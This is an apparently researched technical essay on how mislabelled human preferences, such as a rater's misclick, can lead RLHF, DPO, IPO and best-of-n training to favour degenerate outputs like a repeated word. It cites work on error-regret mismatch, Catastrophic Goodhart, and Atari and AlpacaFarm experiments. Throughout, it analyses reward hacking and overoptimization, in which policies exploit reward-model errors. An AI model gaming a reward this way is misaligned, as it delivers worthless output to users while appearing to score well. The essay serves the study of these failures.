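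Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback reduced the model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model can have low calibration error and still be useless for ranking responses, since one that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have no calibration error.

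In a model with 86 million parameters, Wu found that the average reward gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. When the true gaps are small, the formula for repeated comparisons, p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), predicts halving at 25%, which is between the two results. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

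The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This result is an average over ordinary pairs, so it doesn't show what happened to any unusual response whose only label was wrong. It therefore offers only limited reassurance about degenerate responses, even though a comparison between a repeated word and a good explanation should have a very large gap.

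*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline as it replaced more labels with random ones. It trained reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The score on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, fell from 0.843 with the original labels to 0.804 with a quarter of them random, 0.757 with half random and 0.532 with all random, which is close to guessing.

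### Why high accuracy can hide a dangerous reward

All these tests use pairs of fairly typical responses. If one test pair in 10,000 contains a degenerate response and the reward model gets every such pair wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, too little for any such test to detect. But the policy may produce degenerate responses far more often than they appear in the test set, because the reward model overrates them.

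A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret. This problem is called error-regret mismatch in a summary of a paper by Lukas, Leon Lang and four others for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Regret is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1.

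Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and a worthless response makes up 0.01% of the training data. If the reward model scores everything else correctly but gives this response slightly more than 1, its average error is only about 0.0001. A policy that maximises the reward without a penalty will still choose the worthless response every time, and its regret will be 1.

Lukas and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward model with a sufficiently low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. They prove that any distribution covering all possible responses is safe if the permitted error is small enough. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the least likely response in the distribution. A language model can write so many different texts that some must have a tiny probability, which makes the required error practically impossible to achieve.

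Collecting a better mix of responses can't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the permitted average error is 1% and there are 100 kinds of bad response that don't overlap. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one kind must make up 1% or less. A reward model could be completely wrong about that kind and stay within the limit. Lukas and colleagues suggest, as one rare kind, harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Responses that repeat a single word, such as "blue" or "sky", would add another kind for each word.

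A similar result holds for RLHF with a KL penalty. If the base model gives a bad response a low enough probability, a reward model can predict human choices accurately on the base model's output and still lead to a bad policy. The proof allows the mistaken reward to be large enough to outweigh the penalty. If rewards are limited, a low starting probability can instead keep the policy from favoring the bad response.

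These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could pass the test, but not how often training would produce one. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually performs better than its worst case. A wrong label on a rare response is one way to produce such a reward model, and the mistake would barely change the average error.

Zhu and colleagues found that, on a dataset of summaries, ordinary training and iterative data smoothing produced reward models with similar accuracy, but the policies trained on them differed significantly in true reward.

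### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known method, usually called DPO. They start from the same objective as RLHF, average reward minus a KL penalty, and show that the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward:

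r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

This implicit reward is high when a response is much more likely under the policy than under the base model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), to each labelled pair.

With one label per pair, no finite gap minimises the loss. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy that can set every probability separately. In this setting, fully minimising the loss makes each gap infinite and reduces the probability of every rejected response to zero. A larger β slows this process but doesn't change the result. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for a single observed preference. If a misclick recorded the repeated word as better than the explanation, the policy would eventually stop producing the explanation.

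If a wrong label favours a response that repeats "blue", a model trained with DPO won't necessarily start repeating it. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both decrease. Fisch and colleagues show that a policy can minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning generates new ones and reinforces those with high rewards. A wrong label in DPO may therefore do more harm by suppressing a good response than by promoting a degenerate one.

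The implicit reward is also unreliable for degenerate text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns that this reward is badly calibrated where the base model gives a response little probability, and undefined where the probability is zero. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward of 1 means that the response is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base model. A response of one repeated word that started with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ could have that reward and still almost never appear.

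Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids the infinite gap by giving each pair a fixed target. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains that IPO trains the policy until the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are 1/(2τ) higher than under the base model, where the parameter τ controls the size of the change. With many labels and a flip rate of ε, the wrong labels partly cancel the correct ones, and the average change is (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

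A single flipped label still pushes an IPO policy in the wrong direction, but only by a fixed amount. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the wrong response by about 148. If the base model favoured the explanation over the repeated word by a million to one, the trained policy would still favour it by about 6,700 to one. The same limit applies to correct labels, so IPO may fail to correct a base model that strongly prefers the worse response.

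## How rare a degenerate response must be to stay rare

The KL penalty grows as the policy makes a response more likely than it was under the base model. A worthless response that was rare enough to begin with therefore stays rare, even if a misclick gave it the highest reward. How rare it has to be depends on β and on how much higher its reward is than that of good responses.

### The policy that maximises the objective

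For a single prompt x, which the notation can leave out, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The constant Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for any policy π, into

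β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains what the result means for language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines and describes it as already known in control as inference, a field that treats choosing actions as a statistical problem.

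Suppose the base model gives mediocre answers 90% of the time, good answers 10% of the time and a degenerate response once in a million. A rating error has given the degenerate response the top reward of 1.

| Responses | Reward | Base model | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 90% | 31% | 0.0002% |
| Good | 0.8 | 10% | 69% | 82% |
| Degenerate | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 18% |

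With the stronger penalty, training makes good answers the norm, and about one response in 20,000 is degenerate. With the weaker penalty, mediocre answers almost disappear, but nearly one response in five is degenerate.

Z cancels when two responses are compared, which leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

The odds between two responses therefore depend only on their base odds, the difference in their rewards and β, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the odds.

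### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence about each response, and π* as the posterior.

Their appendix shows that this is literally true when rewards are never positive and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, so it can be read as the probability that y is acceptable, for instance that it is not offensive. The best policy is the base model's distribution conditioned on the response being acceptable.

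For other values of β, exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β. A β of 0.1 therefore counts each verdict ten times, as if ten independent raters had given it, and a β of 0.02 counts it fifty times. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the table, the degenerate response has an acceptance probability of 1 and a good answer has one of 0.82. At a β of 0.1, the good answer's probability falls to 0.135, which the base model's preference for good answers easily outweighs. At a β of 0.02, it falls to 0.000045, which is small enough to overturn a strong prior, even though the verdict came from only one rater, who clicked the wrong button.

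*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as making the update modest and a weak one as nearly treating the evidence as absolute truth.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to distinguish two ways training can fail. The developer can define the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. A rating error makes the target wrong, so better optimisation only brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

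They also object to maximising even a perfect reward without a penalty, because a language model is supposed to produce varied text and reflect its own uncertainty.

### The threshold

Let degenerate responses have a total base probability of p and a reward of R, and let good responses have a total base probability of g and a reward of r_G. The ratio formula shows that the degenerate responses become more likely than the good ones exactly when

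p > g · exp(−(R − r_G)/β).

With R = 1, r_G = 0.8 and g = 0.1, as in the table, the threshold is 0.0135 at β = 0.1 and about 4.5 in a million at β = 0.02. Cutting β to a fifth makes the threshold about 3,000 times stricter because β divides the exponent.

Long strings of nonsense are usually far rarer than this. A token is a word or piece of a word, and its surprise, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A token with 5 nats of surprise has a probability of about 1 in 150. Twenty such tokens in a row have 100 nats of surprise, which is a probability of e^−100, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The two thresholds are 4.3 and 12.3 nats, so such a string stays rarer than the good answers at either β. It would overtake them only if β fell to about 0.002.

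Repetition is less surprising to a language model than random nonsense, because after a few repetitions of "blue" the model predicts another one with high confidence. Suppose each of the first five has a surprise of 5 nats and the model gives each of the next 195 a probability of 95%. The whole string then has a surprise of about 35 nats, of which the last 195 words contribute only about 10. Its probability is still below both thresholds, but by a much smaller margin than its length suggests.

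Short answers are riskier. If the base model answers "Why is the sky blue?" with the single word "Blue" once in 150 attempts, that answer has only 5 nats of surprise. With the top reward, it would be half as likely as the good answers at a β of 0.1, and about 1,500 times as likely at a β of 0.02.

The same calculation applies to good responses that are rare. If an excellent explanation has 100 nats of surprise and no similar responses share its reward, the penalty suppresses it as strongly as the nonsense. The base model's probabilities measure how typical a text is, which is only a rough guide to its quality.

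### When good responses also reach the maximum

If R equals r_G, the exponential factor is 1 and the two groups keep their base-model ratio. Suppose good responses with the top reward have a base probability of 1%, and degenerate ones with the same reward have a base probability of one in a million. For any positive β, there will be one degenerate response for every 10,000 good ones. Weakening the penalty only moves probability away from lower-scoring answers.

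The case matters because a misclick on a scale from 0 to 1 can give a worthless response a score of at most 1. If good answers regularly get full marks, the worthless response can only tie with them. The earlier example is dangerous because good answers score only 0.8, so a misclick can put the worthless response ahead.

The tie need not be exact, because a lead of 0.001 at β = 0.02 raises the odds by only 5%. But the penalty preserves the ratio only while β is above zero. At zero, every mixture of top-scoring responses is equally good under the objective, including one that consists entirely of the degenerate response.

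### A condition for any mix of rewards

Good responses rarely all have the same reward, so a more general condition uses only m, the average reward of the base model's responses outside the degenerate group.

The degenerate responses contribute p · exp(R/β) to Z, or less if some of them score below R. The rest contribute (1 − p) times the average of exp(r/β). Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so this second contribution is at least (1 − p) · exp(m/β). The degenerate responses therefore cannot dominate, meaning that they cannot hold more than half of the policy's probability, if

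p/(1 − p) < exp(−(R − m)/β).

With R = 1 and m = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.0067 at β = 0.1 and about 1.4 in 100 billion at β = 0.02. A string with a probability of e^−100 is far below both values, so it meets the condition. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and m is unknown, the worst case is m = 0, which makes the right-hand side exp(−1/β). The string still meets the condition for any β above 0.01.

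The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be much stricter than needed. If half of the other responses score 0 and half score 1, their average reward is 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the condition requires odds below 0.0067. But the degenerate responses would stay in the minority even with odds as high as 0.5, because the average reward doesn't reflect that training favors the other responses that score 1 just as strongly.

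A developer may want to keep nonsense far below half of responses. For it to stay below one response in 1,000, the degenerate group must have about 6.9 more nats of surprise than the condition requires, and for it to stay below one in a million, about 13.8 more. Each extra nat makes degenerate responses about 2.7 times rarer.

### Policies that fall short of the optimum

The formula assumes that the policy can give every response any probability, which a neural network cannot do because changing the probability of one text also changes that of others. In a comment under his post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) used the formula to argue that RLHF with a penalty need not exploit flaws in the feedback more than picking the best of several samples does. Sam Marks doubted, in the same discussion, that a trained network would come close to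 the distribution in the formula.

Marks's toy model has three modules. One produces text that is both true and persuasive, another produces only true text, and the third produces only persuasive text. Training can change only how much each module contributes. If raters reward persuasiveness and the purely persuasive module is best at it, training makes all the output come from that module, so the output is persuasive but not true, even though truth and persuasiveness were correlated in the original output. Paul Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch can arise only from limits on what the model can represent.

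A looser condition survives this objection. Suppose no reward exceeds 1, and m₀ is the base model's average reward on a prompt. If the trained policy does at least as well as the base model on the penalised objective for that prompt, its penalty cannot exceed 1 − m₀. But a policy that devotes half its probability to responses with base probability p has a divergence of at least ½ ln(1/(4p)), and one that devotes more than half has a larger divergence still. Degenerate responses therefore cannot dominate if

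p < ¼ · exp(−2(1 − m₀)/β).

With m₀ = 0.5, this limit is about 1 in 90,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 in 10²³ at β = 0.02. It applies to any policy that hasn't become worse than its starting point, however imperfectly the developer trained it. A string with 100 nats of surprise still passes at both values of β. The two hundred repetitions of "blue", at 35 nats, pass only at β = 0.1.

Neither condition describes how the model changes during training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

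### Counting the whole class

The probability p must be the total for all degenerate responses that receive the high reward, not just the probability of the one a rater misjudged. Any particular four-sentence explanation of the sky's colour is extremely improbable, since the same content can be worded in very many ways. Good answers have a substantial total probability because there are many of them, and the same can be true of bad ones.

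A neural reward model may give the same mistaken reward to other repetitive strings. Suppose it does so for each of 50,000 words repeated to each of 1,000 lengths, and each string has about 35 nats of surprise. Together, these 50 million strings have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, or 17 nats of surprise. That is still above the 12.3-nat threshold at β = 0.02, but the margin has shrunk from 23 nats to 5.

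There is also reason to expect p to be larger than these examples suggest, because raters judge only text that a model has produced. If they see 60,000 responses sampled from the base model and one is looping text, the best estimate of how often the model loops is about 1 in 60,000. That is well below the threshold of 0.0135 at β = 0.1, but nearly four times the threshold of 4.5 in a million at β = 0.02. The exact string may have been extremely unlikely even though looping text in general was common enough to appear in the sample. The effect of mislabelling a response from the base model therefore depends largely on whether the reward model generalises from that string to others of its kind.

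Sampling can put an upper limit on p. If a developer draws 100,000 responses from the base model and finds no degenerate ones, p is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. In the running example, that is enough to rule out a takeover at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.02. Someone must also recognise the degenerate responses, and the reward model cannot be used for this because it may overrate them.

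### Resetting the base model and weakening the penalty

Developers sometimes train a policy, make it the new base model and start again. If the reward and β stay the same, each round multiplies every response's probability by another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β), and the threshold becomes

g · exp(−k(R − r_G)/β).

Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.02. Each round may seem to change the model only slightly, because the penalty measures distance from the latest base model rather than the original one. With the rewards in the running example, the string with 100 nats of surprise would become more likely than the good answers after 49 rounds at β = 0.1, or after 10 at β = 0.02.

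When each round uses new labels, the odds of a response depend on the sum of its rewards across rounds. Suppose a misclick gives the degenerate response a reward of 1 in one round, but raters correctly score it 0 in the next four, while good answers score 0.8 each time. The degenerate response gains 0.2 on the good answers once and loses 0.8 four times. At β = 0.1, its odds relative to the good answers fall by a factor of e^30 over the five rounds. New labels don't correct the error if the display cuts off long responses in every round, because the same error is then added each time.

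If R is greater than r_G, the threshold approaches zero as β approaches zero. Any response the base model can produce, however improbable, will overtake the good ones once β is small enough, provided its reward stays even slightly higher. Without a KL penalty, then, being rare under the base model doesn't keep a degenerate response rare, and training has to rely on something else to prevent degenerate text.

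### Rewards without a cap

All the numbers so far assume rewards between 0 and 1. The formula also works on other scales, where the gap between rewards can be much larger. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, a reward lead of 10 multiplies a degenerate response's odds against good answers by e^100. The twenty-token string, which began at 4 in 10⁴⁴, would become about ten times as likely as good answers that began at 10%. Reward models fitted to isolated comparisons can produce gaps this large if nothing constrains them.

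In the discussion under Buck's post, LawrenceC gave an example of how a single huge reward defeats the penalty. The example has a million normal sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. LawrenceC thought it would be very tricky, if not impossible, to set the penalty so that training improves the reward without making the model repeat the adversarial sentence over and over.

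If all the sentences start out equally likely, the formula requires β to exceed about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence's probability below half. A penalty that strong also prevents nearly all learning. The best normal sentence becomes only 1.4% more likely than the worst, and the average reward of normal sentences rises only from 50 to 50.1.

Capping the adversarial reward at 100 removes the conflict. With β = 10, the average reward of the normal sentences rises from 50 to 90, and the adversarial sentence appears about once in 100,000 responses. LawrenceC had allowed for this exception by limiting the objection to large upward errors that the developer does not clip.

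### Heavy-tailed errors

Beyond the simple case of one outlier, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with no maximum, where larger and larger errors occur with smaller and smaller probabilities. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly large values become rare under the base model.

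A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, the distribution is heavy-tailed, and exceeding a value ten times as large is only a thousand times less likely.

With heavy-tailed rewards, the sum Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They prove this by moving a little probability to extreme rewards. Giving rewards above t a probability of 10/t is enough to add about 10 to the average. The table compares the resulting divergence for a heavy tail, 1/t³, and a light one, e^(−t).

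| Rewards raised above t | New probability | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no divergence from the base model as rewards become more extreme, while with a light tail the required divergence levels off near 10. A second theorem shows that with light-tailed rewards, if a policy's divergence shrinks to zero, its average reward must return to the base model's.

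These theorems carry over to language models because each new token extends the text in a predictable way and the reward depends only on the finished text. The theorems make no assumption about how error and true value are related. If the true value is light-tailed and the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose learned reward grows without limit while their true value approaches a level no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

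The theorem describes a milder outcome than the name suggests. A policy of this kind behaves like the base model nearly all the time, and in the last row of the table it produces an extreme response once in 100,000 attempts. It no longer learns anything from the reward, however. Training won't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would keep growing, which could still produce good responses.

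They are more pessimistic when the developer holds the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β during training. In their informal model, a policy can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited errors are. To exploit more extreme errors at the same divergence, it can lower quality or exploit errors less often. Once the reward is large, lowering quality loses less reward. They therefore think true value will probably end up near the base model's, but they do not prove this.

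They prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, the reward has a continuous distribution, and true value has no upper limit, then the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under the rarity bound, by contrast, all protection disappears as β approaches zero. The results differ because this one assumes that error and value are independent and that value has no upper limit. Very high rewards then come partly from very good responses, so selecting for reward also selects for value.

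A misclick that gives top marks to a repeated word severely violates the independence assumption, because the error is large as a result of the response being worthless. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, and add that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the theorem false. The rarity bound doesn't require independence, but it requires a limit on the reward and an estimate of p.

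### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for the chatbot's texts both looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

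Strictly speaking, no such reward can be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, so the reward has a maximum. The practical question is whether the rewards behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

Random samples rarely include extremes, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for the chatbot's own texts, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but gain only 0.026 in average reward.

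The rarity condition leads to the same conclusion. The sequence scores 2.57 above the average and has 1,340 nats of surprise, so it cannot dominate unless β falls below about 0.002. That is far below the 0.03 and 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used, although they worked with different reward models and scales.

The result is reassuring about that sequence, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out heavier tails elsewhere. The search also looked for the highest reward regardless of how likely the text was. A short or repetitive response with a lower reward could be a greater threat, because the lead a response needs falls by β with each nat less of surprise. At β = 0.03, the condition would stop ruling out a takeover by a response with 20 nats of surprise once its lead over the average reached only 0.6.

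## What wrong labels do in actual training runs

The formula for the best policy includes every response, however rare, but a training run can learn only from responses the policy generates. If the policy never generates the repeated word during training, a misclick in its favour has no direct effect, no matter how high the reward or how weak the KL penalty.

### Responses that never turn up

If a response has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When N × p is small, this is almost exactly N × p. Ziegler and colleagues sampled about two million continuations in a run. In a run of that size, a response with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice. The string with 100 nats of surprise would appear about once in 10³⁷ runs. Even the 50 million looping strings considered earlier, which together had 17 nats of surprise, would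 have only a 6% chance of appearing at all in a run.

Sampling a wrongly rewarded response once does little to make it more likely. Suppose the policy is a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A plain policy-gradient step changes each score, on average, in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If a response has a probability of one in a million, its score hardly changes per step. A response that starts ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many steps to become dominant.

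Good answers become common much sooner than the degenerate response. In the running example, good answers start at 10% of the output and the degenerate response at one in a million. Good answers have a reward of 0.8, and by the time they make up nearly all the output, the degenerate response's advantage has fallen from 0.47 to 0.2. A developer who stops training at that point gets a good policy, even if the objective has no penalty and still favours the degenerate response.

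Ziegler and colleagues measured how far their trained policies fell short of the best policy on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They drew many continuations from the base model and reweighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best policy's reward. After two million training samples, the trained policies were still well below this estimate, though further training closed most of the gap. The estimate would not account for a degenerate response with an enormous reward if that response never appeared among the continuations.

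### How training can still reach them

A neural policy is not a table. Because each update also affects similar texts, training can approach a rare response by degrees.

Suppose the reward model has learned to favour repetition in general, so that each extra "blue" raises the reward a little. The policy writes the word twice in a row in one response out of 100, and training turns this into a habit. One in 100 of those responses then has a third "blue", and training reinforces that too. After ten such steps, the policy regularly writes a text that initially had a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. No run would have found that text directly, but each step might need only a few hundred samples. If the wrong label had raised the reward of only one exact string, training would have had no intermediate responses to reinforce.

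Something like this must have happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on the sentiment classifier without a penalty. The gibberish about sound that flowed easily has nine words. If each word had only 5 nats of surprise under the base model, that model would have produced the whole string with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁰, yet the string appeared in both samples that the researchers published for that passage. The classifier presumably gave high scores to many less extreme texts earlier in training.

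Current recipes that set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero for automatically checkable problems remove the limit on how likely initially rare text can become. They rely on the policy seldom sampling degenerate text and on a check that gibberish is unlikely to pass. If the reward instead comes from a model trained on human labels, successive increases in reward may lead the policy to degenerate text that it would never have sampled at the start.

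Experiments have given mixed results on how much a penalty for diverging from the base model helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes runs in which a "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and a weaker proxy supplied the reward. Runs with different penalties had the same gold score at any given divergence from the base model. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. It also widened the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score, so the researchers set it to zero in their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warn that its effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

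Even with β at zero, the training algorithm in those runs slowed the policy's drift from the base model. The runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm in early RLHF, which discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent version. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but the researchers say they don't know why.

By contrast, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning β raised PPO's gold score, although a method that also retrained the reward model during the run scored higher. Neither set of experiments deliberately added wrong labels, and a gold score averages over ordinary responses, so neither tests whether the penalty stops the policy from producing a rare response with one mistaken label.

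### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the base model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. There is no policy to train, so the effect of a wrong label is easy to calculate. Suppose a misclick has put one response ahead of every other, and its base probability is p. It wins whenever it appears among the n samples:

P(it wins) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

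The response with the top reward wins more than half the time once p exceeds 1 − 0.5^(1/n), which is about 0.7% at n = 100. The table also shows how often two of the earlier degenerate responses would win if they had the top reward.

| n | Probability needed to dominate | "Blue" as a one-word answer (1 in 150) | Looping text (1 in 60,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 10% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.69% | 49% | 0.17% |
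| 1,024 | 0.068% | 99.9% | 1.7% |

If the model samples a response with probability p, best-of-n selects it with probability at most n × p, so it cannot make any response more than n times as likely, however large the reward. In LawrenceC's example, a KL penalty strong enough to suppress the adversarial sentence prevented nearly all learning. Best-of-100 raises the average reward of the normal sentences from 50 to 99 and selects the adversarial sentence once in 10,000 prompts.

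Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. Under best-of-100, a response that leads all others by 0.001 becomes up to 100 times as likely, the same as if it led by 1,000. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, a lead of 0.001 raises a response's odds relative to another by only 1%.

If no two rewards tie, the divergence of best-of-n output from the base model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,024, so even best-of-1,024 stays closer to the base model than the policy that Ziegler and colleagues allowed to drift by 10 nats.

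The limit of n applies to a single round. In expert iteration, the developer fine-tunes the model on the winning responses and can then sample from the new model. Suppose one response scored higher than every other and began with a probability of one in a million. If each fine-tuned model produced responses exactly as often as they had won, that response's probability at n = 100 would rise to about 1 in 10,000 after one round, about 1% after two and about 63% after three.

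### Mislabelled clips in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested label errors in complete training runs on nine video games. A reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long, and an agent then trained on the predicted rewards for 50 million steps. In most runs, a program made the comparisons from the true game score, so the researchers could corrupt a chosen share of the labels and measure the effect on the agent's score.

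In separate runs, human contractors made mistakes at rates of 5% to 10%. Adding mistakes to the program's labels at those rates had little effect in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and the program marks them as equal. Only a few comparisons carry any information, and a mistake in one of them has little to counteract it, like a misclick that is the only label on a response.

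The 5% to 10% error rate is one of the few observed for this kind of labelling, but it comes from short clips of games and doesn't separate misclicks from misreadings. The contractors also applied their own ideas of good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. Label errors therefore explain only part of the poor result with human labels.

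These agents' closest equivalent to a language model repeating one word was what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits". Contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The reward model learned this preference, and the agent got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The contractors had meant to encourage exploration, so the problem did not come from misclicks.

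Continued labelling during training limited the damage from errors in the reward model. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent exploited those errors in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and its predicted reward soared while its game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the score dropped in this way only temporarily, especially with noisy labels. A behaviour that the reward model overrates soon becomes common, so it appears in new comparisons and raters label it correctly.

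### Flipped labels and language models

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect in language models. Its simulator used 13 artificial annotators, made from different prompts to three OpenAI models, to compare pairs of responses. The policy started from LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, after fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. They then measured win rate, the share of prompts on which the artificial annotators, without flips, preferred the trained policy's response to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

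They chose 25% after training reward models with 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped and using each for best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 1,024. The lowest rate at which they saw overoptimization was 25%, where the win rate rose and then fell as n increased. In a separate test, they varied the annotators and the flips independently. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or from all 13 annotators, so the flips accounted for most of the overoptimization.

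The best n was around 16. The decline beyond it can't have come mainly from extremely rare text, because a response with a probability of one in a million wins only 0.1% of the time at n = 1,024. The reward model must have been overrating responses that the base model wrote fairly often. Flipping a quarter of the labels can easily cause this because the errors affect every kind of response, unlike a single misclick that raises the score of one very rare response.

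Dubois and colleagues used a flip rate of 25% to represent everything that makes people answer inconsistently, including toss-ups. That rate would be implausibly high for misclicks alone. When they compared single annotations with the majority of three others, the disagreement rate was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the 13 simulated annotators and 0.43 for the 13 simulated annotators with flips. Training on human labels also led to overoptimization. The researchers suggest that the variability of those labels is partly responsible, but people differ from GPT-4 in other ways too.

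Real people then judged some of the trained policies. The starting model won 44% of comparisons with Davinci003. After PPO on human labels, it won 55%, and after PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, 50%. The policy trained on labels from the 13 simulated annotators, with a quarter of those labels flipped, won 43%, so people saw no improvement. Label errors may not be the only cause. When the simulated annotators judged without flipping, the win rate rose from 36.7% for the starting model to 46.8% for that policy, which suggests that it had learned their preferences and that people did not share them.

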